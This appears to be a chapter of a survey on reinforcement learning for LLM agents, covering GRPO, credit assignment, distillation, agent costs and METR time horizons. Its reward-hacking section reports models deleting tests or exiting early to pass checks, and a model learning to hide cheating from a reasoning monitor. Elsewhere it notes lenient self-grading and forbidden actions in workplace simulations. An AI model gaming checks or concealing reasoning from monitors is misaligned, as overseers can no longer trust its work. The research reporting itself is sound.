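*Verifiable rewards* come from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a proof checker for a theorem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, call them a driving force behind recent gains in reasoning. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

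1. The model makes several attempts at one task.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward R, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Software converts each reward into an *advantage*, A, by comparing it with the rest of the group.
4. The training algorithm changes the weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

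The advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and two of the fixes pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. In simplified form, the update is:

change in θ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(attempt i)

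Here ∇ gives the direction to move θ to make attempt i more likely. A single success among eight would have an advantage of +2.65, so rare successes have more influence. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. That network takes extra memory and computation, and its estimates can be inaccurate for long attempts. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

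This kind of training greatly improved mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 71.0% on the AIME 2024 math competition, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same pretrained model. The gain on long practical tasks was smaller at first. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the related model DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%.

### One reward for hundreds of actions

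When a model uses tools, an attempt is a long series of actions and results, often with one reward at the end. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions contributed to that reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on this problem and cites one software-engineering setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if the maintenance assistant ruins a fix with one wrong command at step 3, GRPO penalises the sensible steps after it just as much.

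Useful habits can still emerge over many attempts, but slowly. Suppose half of the assistant's attempts begin by reproducing the bug, and these succeed 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. The attempts that reproduce the bug have an average advantage of (0.30 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +0.12. But each single attempt has an advantage of either +1.73 or −0.58, so chance variation can obscure the difference in a small sample. Their average would be two standard errors above zero only after more than 300 such attempts.

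One remedy is to compare individual steps as well as complete attempts. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two comparisons in proportions that depend on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response at each step. In household and shopping simulations, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, this method had the highest average success of those tested.

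Zhang also shows that a text record may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt, because the result can depend on something the record omits, such as the state of a database. A reliable comparison requires restoring the environment to its state before the action and then trying an alternative. This is easy in a game but takes a lot of resources for a large software project.

### Recovery from mistakes

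Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested which part of an agent's behaviour improves. They put Qwen3-4B in identical situations before and after GRPO training and drew 16 actions from each version. They scored the actions by their exact value on FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, and by the share of unit tests passed on DeepCoder-MT, a programming test. They then repeated the comparison just after planting a mistake.

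| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose better actions | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a planted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Final success after a planted mistake, before → after training | 22.9% → 38.5% | 38.6% → 51.3% |

The trained model was no better at choosing single actions in general, but it was much better at recovering from mistakes, which Ross's first network could not do. On DeepCoder-MT, average action quality fell during training while rewards for complete attempts rose.

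Recovery takes extra turns, so the trained model's lead shrank when it had few turns, and on some tasks it did worse than the untrained one. Recovery also doesn't help with irreversible actions. The maintenance assistant can rerun a failed test, but it may not be able to restore customer records it deleted during the database migration. Zhu and colleagues got steadier results by varying the turn limit during training, which also reduced the decline in single actions. Exact rewards for each step helped on FrozenLake too. But on a tool-use test with no exact way to score steps, methods with finer credit assignment did about as well as GRPO.

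### How DeepSeek trained V4

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a complete version of this process. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, using high-quality examples and then GRPO. It also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort by varying the context window and length penalty.

For tasks with no automatic check, DeepSeek wrote scoring guides and had the model in training grade the attempts, while reinforcement learning also improved its grading. According to DeepSeek, this gives robust scores with few human labels. But GPT-5 graded its own failing programs leniently, which is a reason to test such grades against an independent measure.

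DeepSeek then combined more than ten specialists into one model by *on-policy distillation*. The combined model, called the student, writes its own attempts. For each token, a specialist provides the probabilities that it would have given to every possible next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ πᵢ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Here πᵢ is the policy of specialist i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a test has failed, and the student is equally likely to read the error message or edit the test. The coding specialist gives these actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The difference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to 0 when the student matches the specialist.

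The student gets guidance on every token instead of one reward per attempt, and gets it in the situations its own mistakes create. Ross fixed his racing network similarly, by letting it drive while he supplied the correct steering. DeepSeek had used a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks for V3.2, but replaced it because mixed training and direct merging of weights often reduce performance.

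Compressed attention makes attempts of up to a million tokens practical, and DeepSeek runs them on a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once. Other jobs or hardware faults can interrupt an attempt, so the software saves every token as the model writes it. Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would teach the model to write less, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption. The platform also records the result of each command, so a resumed attempt does not run the same command twice.

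The finished V4-Pro resolved 80.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8%. The score reflects pretraining as well as the later stages, so it doesn't measure the contribution of reinforcement learning.

### What other developers disclosed in 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training. It teaches models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), puts more emphasis on the first stage, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

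Reinforcement learning before release can make a large difference to a model's capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of error in predicting unseen text, but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning.

According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, the coding company Cursor trained its model for agentic work starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It continued pretraining with an emphasis on code, then used reinforcement learning in nearly the same harness that customers use. Lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning, which supports Pachocki's emphasis.

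Cursor also trains the model on real user interactions and releases updated versions. Each version has fixed weights, but the product can improve from feedback when a new version replaces the old one. The new weights go to everyone who uses that version, so this differs from correcting an assistant for one team.

### Compute and diminishing returns

Reinforcement learning took up a small share of the training compute for early reasoning models. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimated that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but warned that such training could soon make up most of the total training compute.

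Cursor's Composer 2.5 may be an example. According to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, about 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. The figure combines the two, so the share for reinforcement learning alone could be much lower.

Reinforcement learning's share of computation also understates its share of chip time, because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as long in reinforcement learning.

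More training gives smaller and smaller gains. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a scaling law in which performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases. A common form is:

performance = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᵇ)

R₀ is the score before training, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and b sets the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and b is 1, it reaches 40% at C_mid, 56.4% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. The paper found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, so better pretraining can produce gains that more reinforcement learning cannot.

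Such curves are not always reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that how well early results predicted later ones depended on the training data and the subject tested.

### Little information per token

Long attempts are also an inefficient source of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model gains about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining. A reward for success or failure provides at most 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt. That is less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for the reasoning problems of o1's time, and less than 1 bit per million tokens for the longest tasks.

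In the bug-fixing example, each attempt has a 25% chance of success, so its result provides 0.81 bits. If each attempt takes 131,000 tokens, all eight provide about 6.5 bits from about a million tokens, compared with roughly 3 million bits from the same amount of text in pretraining.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing that a fix works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Rewards for partial success can also add information. In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

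According to the essay, the main drawback will be a loss of breadth, because models will improve more on the tasks developers choose than on others. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, one improved while the other got worse.

### New abilities or greater reliability

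Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They often test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only improves reliability, the original model should match the trained one when k is large.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which reports these results, concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve without enabling it to solve new ones. The evidence for the drop in pass@64 is weak, because the model solved only one fewer problem after training, 19 out of 30 instead of 20.

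In a stronger experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the gain to individual tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. Making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, by itself raised the score to 13.2%.

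The original model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something steered it. But those few tokens nearly doubled the average answer length. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect, so the trained model had learned something about when to change its line of reasoning.

By contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started with programming tasks that the original model never solved in its samples. Rewarding only complete success would have made every advantage 0, so the researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed. The rate of complete success stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps. After the researchers switched to rewarding only complete success, the model eventually solved nearly all the tasks.

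*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent rewards had a similar effect, raising a behaviour's probability from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. This is weaker evidence of a new ability, because at 0.5% the original model would almost certainly show the behaviour at least once in a thousand attempts.

Cheng and colleagues found that pass@1024 usually fell on mathematical tests after training on mathematics, but it rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from 16 answers by the original model. Some of those strategies were probably just rare, because a strategy that appears in 5% of answers has a 44% chance of being absent from a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues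 also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

The distinction matters less for long projects. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models trained on multi-step tasks kept their lead as the number of attempts grew, even though the original model might have chosen most of the same individual actions. If an assistant must recover from all five mistakes in a migration, a 60% chance of recovering from each gives it an 8% chance of success. Raising that 60% to 90% gives it a 59% chance. A team would reasonably call that improvement a new ability, although the assistant could already make each repair.

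### Reward hacking in training

Reward hacking is more persistent when it happens in training, because the behavior becomes part of θ and appears in every later context. Suppose one of the two successful bug fixes in the group of eight passed only because the model deleted the failing test. If the checker doesn't detect the deletion, both attempts get an advantage of +1.73, and training makes the model more likely to delete tests.

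In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a coding model in training found it could make a program exit before all the unit tests ran, which the checker counted as success. The researchers used another model to look for such cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the coding model's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions.

Adding this monitor's verdict to the reward reduced cheating at first. With more training, the coding model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed it, so the monitor missed the cheating. Using such a monitor to find faults in the checker, and then repairing them, is therefore safer than including its verdict in the reward. Cursor also used monitoring tools against reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

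## What a long task costs under each method

Long contexts, notes, sub-calls and repeated attempts add a cost to every task, while training costs a lot once and then little or nothing extra per task. A single task of 500 steps, about two and a half days of work for the maintenance assistant, makes the methods easier to compare. The calculations rest on these assumptions:

- The first call reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The model writes 500 of them, including its reasoning, and a tool returns the other 1,500.
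- The model is Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it in late 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.
- The model writes 100 tokens per second, and a step takes 30 seconds including the tool.
- Every method finishes the task equally well, which is unrealistic but separates cost from quality.

### Rereading the whole history

In the basic loop, the first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the last one million, the limit of the model's window. If each of T steps adds a tokens, the total is:

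a(1 + 2 + … + T) = aT(T + 1)/2 ≈ aT²/2

With a = 2,000 and T = 500, the model reads about 250 million tokens. Only one million of them are distinct, so it reads each one about 250 times on average. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple the reading. At $8 per million tokens, the reading costs $2,004, and the 250,000 tokens the model writes cost another $10.

### Prompt caching

Few customers would pay that, because providers offer *prompt caching*. The provider keeps the KV cache from one call and reuses it when the next call begins with the same text. For Fable 5.2, storing new text costs $10 per million tokens and reading stored text costs $0.20, a fortieth of the normal input price. The 500 steps then cost:

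- $10.00 to store one million new tokens
- $49.90 to read 249.5 million stored tokens
- $10.00 for output

The total falls from $2,014 to about $70. The cost of reading still grows with the square of the number of steps, but it exceeds the cost of storing and writing new text only after about 200 steps. At a tenth of the input price, the discounted rate for most older Claude models, the task would cost about $220.

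Caching also narrows the price gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 for input and output, but cache reads cost $0.20 on both, so the task would cost $60 on Opus 5.5, only 14% less than on Fable 5.2.

The standard cache lasts five minutes. If the assistant has 500,000 tokens in its context and waits more than five minutes for a test, the next call has to store them all again for $5 instead of reading them for 10 cents. A one-hour cache costs $16 per million tokens to write, which would add only $6 to the whole task, but it would expire before the assistant's six-hour test suite finished.

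### Compaction

Suppose the harness replaces the context with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 100,000 tokens. The model reads 2.55 million tokens over the 50 steps of the first cycle and 2.52 million over the 45 steps of each of the ten later cycles, for a total of 27.75 million. It reads another million tokens to write the ten summaries.

Without caching, compaction reduces the cost from $2,014 to $244. With caching, the cost falls only from $70 to $31, although the model reads about a ninth as much. New text costs $20 under both methods, and each compaction costs about 52 cents, mostly for writing the summary. With cache reads this cheap, saving money is a weaker reason to compact. A team might reasonably pay the extra $39 to keep a customer's warning in the context, if the model can still use a context that long.

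### Sub-calls, repeated attempts and an attached module

A manager could instead divide the work among 20 sub-agents. Suppose each starts with 10,000 tokens of background and takes 30 steps, 25 for its share of the work and 5 to find information that another agent has already found. The manager takes 20 steps. Together they read 25 million tokens and cost $32 with caching, about the same as compaction.

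The sub-agents could also use a cheaper model. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and five times as much for longer ones. With Haiku sub-agents and a Fable manager, the task would cost $1.43. Anthropic recommends Haiku for work such as classification and extraction, so it would suit sorting bug reports better than migrating a database.

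Repeated scored attempts would cost $157 if the assistant did the whole task five times with compaction and a judge read 100,000 tokens of each result. If each attempt also kept a 10,000-token record of every earlier attempt in its context, the extra reading would add at least $10.

An attached module like Best-of-Q's ranking network needs several proposals to choose from. If two more proposals add 200 tokens to each step, they add $4 to the cost of the task. Running the module on three million tokens adds 30 cents at Haiku's price, which brings the total to $35, but the team has to collect training data first.

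| Method | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching | Time | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history at every step | 250 million | $2,014 | $70 | 4.2 hours | None |
| Compaction | 29 million | $244 | $31 | 4.5 hours | None |
| 20 parallel sub-agents | 25 million | $213 | $32 | 25 minutes | None |
| Five scored attempts with compaction | 144 million | $1,224 | $157 | 4.5 hours in parallel, 22 in sequence | None |
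| Compaction with an attached module | 32 million, including the module's 3 million | $248 | $35 | 4.7 hours | About $18,000 |

### Waiting time and memory

The sub-agents save hours only if their tasks are independent. In the database migration, one sub-agent may have to wait for another to convert a shared file.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, calculate the cost of waiting by multiplying the time a model spends writing by the average US wage, $33.54 an hour. At that rate, the compaction run, which writes 350,000 tokens in 58 minutes, has a waiting cost of about $33, slightly more than its $31 bill. In one of their comparisons, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting. This method overstates the cost when an agent works overnight or while its user does something else.

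Customers can pay more for faster results or less for slower ones. Fable 5.2's fast mode doubles the price and generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. For the compaction run, it would cost an extra $31 and save at most 35 minutes, because most of the 4.5 hours goes to tools and other delays. Batch processing halves the price for work that can wait. It suits thousands of independent sub-calls but not a chain of 500 steps that each depend on the last.

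Accelerator memory is mainly the provider's concern, and customers pay for it through token prices. With ordinary grouped-query attention, the final million-token context takes about 246 GB. The 20 sub-agents together take 344 GB, but only for the few minutes when all of them are near the end of their work. Memory is much less of a constraint for designs with smaller caches, like the one by Wei and colleagues.

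### When training once is cheaper

Training pays for itself when the savings on later tasks exceed its one-off cost. If training costs F and reduces the cost of each task from c₁ to c₂, that takes this many tasks:

N = F/(c₁ − c₂)

Best-of-Q's network learned from about 300,000 recorded steps. Collecting that many would cost about $18,000 at 6 cents per step, the price in the compaction run. If the module makes one attempt as reliable as five scored ones, it saves $122 per task and recovers the $18,000 after about 150 tasks, or just over a year of work for one assistant. A company with 20 such assistants would recover it in under three weeks.

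Training the language model itself costs far more, but the developer can spread the cost over all its customers. If an extra $10 million of training saves $10 per task, it pays off after a million tasks. The saving often comes from using fewer tokens. Epoch AI reports that to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. The two models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so it may account for only part of the saving.

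### What multi-agent systems cost in practice

Real multi-agent systems usually cost more than the sub-agents in the table, because they do more work in total as well as dividing it. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chats in 2025, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The company's multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal research test, and running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90%. However, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, so a single agent with the same token budget might have achieved much of the gain.

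Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies, many of which compared a multi-agent system with one answer from a single model. In 53 of 123 comparisons that the multi-agent system won on those terms, the gain disappeared when the single model could answer several times.

One of the nine studies tested *debate*, in which agents read each other's answers and then revise their own. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, written before they read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation than the debate.

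Debate is expensive because each agent reads all the others. With K agents and T rounds, its token use equals that of this many separate answers:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of a call's tokens that the model writes. If r is 0.5, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from dividing a problem that fits in one context. It treats the messages between agents as a function of the full context, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than that context does. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, so it is weaker for long inputs, where real models miss a lot.

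How many times more tokens one method uses than another also depends on the tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs because the single-agent tasks included the most demanding type. The multi-agent runs still took the longest.

### Accuracy against cost

Benchmarks increasingly report cost alongside accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots the two for each benchmark and marks the agents with the best accuracy for their cost, which form the *Pareto frontier*. An agent off the frontier is a poor choice on that test because another agent is at least as accurate and costs no more.

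Expensive agents often do no better than cheaper ones. In *Frontier3DBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on 3D scenes and worlds, Sol scored 66.02 at about $1.01 per task, Astra scored 63.85 at $5.58, and Opus scored 62.29 at $21.17.

Even among setups with the best trade-offs between cost and accuracy, a small gain in accuracy can be expensive. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of computer system failures in 90 cases. One setup was right 85.6% of the time for about 5 cents per case. The most accurate setup was right in three more cases, or 88.9% of the time, for 26 cents per case.

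Small samples make many such steps uncertain. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) checked 35 steps along the frontiers of seven benchmarks and found that 27 were too small to distinguish from chance. On one set of software tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 percentage points higher than a rival that cost $34.16. With 48 tasks, that gap in scores was not statistically significant.

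The cost of failure matters too. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of everyday digital tasks at 10 cents per task attempted, and GPT-6 Sol passed 38.96% at 87 cents. Luna is cheaper per task passed, at 31 cents compared with $2.24. But if each failure takes an hour of a person's time at $33.54, Sol's higher pass rate saves about $2.18 per task attempted, which is more than the extra 77 cents it costs.

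### When more computation does not help

Most leading models have a *reasoning effort* setting that controls how much they think and check before answering. More effort usually improves average performance. In *ShellBench* (2026), 18 of 19 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest.

The gains from higher effort settings are uneven. On *EverydayBench*, going from the lowest to the highest setting raised GPT-6 Sol's pass rate from 29.87% to 45.45% at five times the cost, but going from "high" to "xhigh" cost 22% more and lowered the pass rate from 38.96% to 36.36%. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, but medium took twice as long and cost about twice as much.

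Sun and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol's results at high and xhigh effort on 89 command-line tasks. At xhigh, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. Each setting had only one run, and in a repeated experiment such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The results are therefore weak evidence that extra effort does harm, but they show that a user who pays for it may get no benefit.

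On software issues that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as reasoning effort increased. The model made 28.4 calls instead of 14.7 and reread a longer history on each one. Turning reasoning off can also raise costs. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

A cheaper policy is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the result fails a check. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the command-line tasks, this raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Comparing it with a single attempt at high effort is unfair, because this policy allows a second attempt and uses a reliable checker to decide when to make it. The maintenance assistant could use this policy for bugs that its tests cover, but not for mistakes that would appear only on a customer's system.

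### Why averages mislead

The same agent can spend very different amounts on the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software issues four times each. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

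A few expensive runs can account for most of the spending. If 90 tasks cost $5 each and 10 cost $100 each, the median is $5 but the average is $14.50, and the ten expensive tasks make up 69% of the total. The budget therefore depends on the average, even though the median better describes a typical task. The recursive language model's costs followed this pattern, with a few runs in which it had difficulty raising the average.

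Rereading makes the effect worse. If half of an agent's tasks take 250 steps and half take 750, the average is still 500 steps, but the agent reads an average of about 313 million tokens per task, instead of the 250 million it would read if every task took 500 steps.

A spending limit protects the budget but also stops some runs that would have succeeded. Asking the agent for an estimate does not solve the problem, because the models in Bai and colleagues' study consistently underestimated their own token use, and their estimates correlated only weakly with the actual amounts (0.39 at most).

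### Falling prices

These dollar figures will soon be out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 5- to 10-fold a year.

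If costs fell 13-fold in a year, the $31 compaction run would cost about $2.35 and five scored attempts about $12. The 13-fold estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, and the cost of long agent tasks may fall at a different rate. A team that always uses the best model also sees a smaller drop. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1.

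Falling prices weaken the case for training a module to save money. At constant prices, the module in the example saves one team about $17,600 in its first year. If the savings shrink 13-fold each year, they never total more than about $6,850, and the training data costs $18,000. The team would do better to pay for repeated attempts and wait for them to get cheaper, unless the module also makes the assistant more accurate.

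Cheaper tokens have not reduced total spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Customers use the savings to run longer tasks, run more agents and choose higher effort settings, so chips and memory stay scarce.

Lower token prices do not shorten a chain of dependent steps or restore details lost in a summary. If all token prices fell by the same proportion, rereading the whole history would still cost more than twice as much as compaction, and the gap would widen as tasks got longer.

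Cheap repeated runs help when a team can discard the bad results, as with code patches, but they cannot undo an action such as sending a customer an offer. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces where emails and promises take effect immediately. The best agent completed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% all three times. Higher effort reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%.

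## Evidence on agent-like operation

A finished agent combines a trained model, a harness and some form of memory, so the four tests from the maintenance example apply to the whole agent. As of late 2026, the best systems pass two of the tests under favourable conditions. They finish long software tasks whose results a program can check, and they revise their plans in unfamiliar games. They only partly pass the other two, which are keeping information and improving from feedback. Their success varies a lot between kinds of task.

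### Pursuing a goal over many steps

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It counts length in human working time, and a model's *50% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
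2. METR combines the model with a harness, which its staff choose and adjust on a small separate set of tasks.
3. The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time.
4. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them if necessary.
5. METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each task length.

The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

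Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50% for any β.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

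A 50% success rate is far below what a team would accept from a colleague. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. About six 27-hour tasks fit in a month of full-time work. If the model has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at all six.

Trying again helps less than these odds suggest. METR found that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third, so a second attempt could help only with the remaining third.

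The horizon also differs from the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 27 hours may take an agent only a few. METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Sorting 3,000 bug reports would not count as a long task, because many people could split it up. But a self-contained task doesn't test whether an agent returns to a database migration after two weeks of fixing unrelated bugs.

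### How far to trust the horizon

The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

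Equal proportional increases in task length also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

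Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and horizons elsewhere can be much shorter. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when scoring covers the whole result instead of only what an automatic check can verify.

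The November report included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies are also lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. With β at 1, a 27-hour horizon would predict about 90% success on a three-hour task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

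Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizons he compares are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But the larger numbers overstate the conflict because they are extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work and compares its horizons to the work of a new hire with little background in the project. A model can therefore do very well on METR's tasks and much worse on a company's own.

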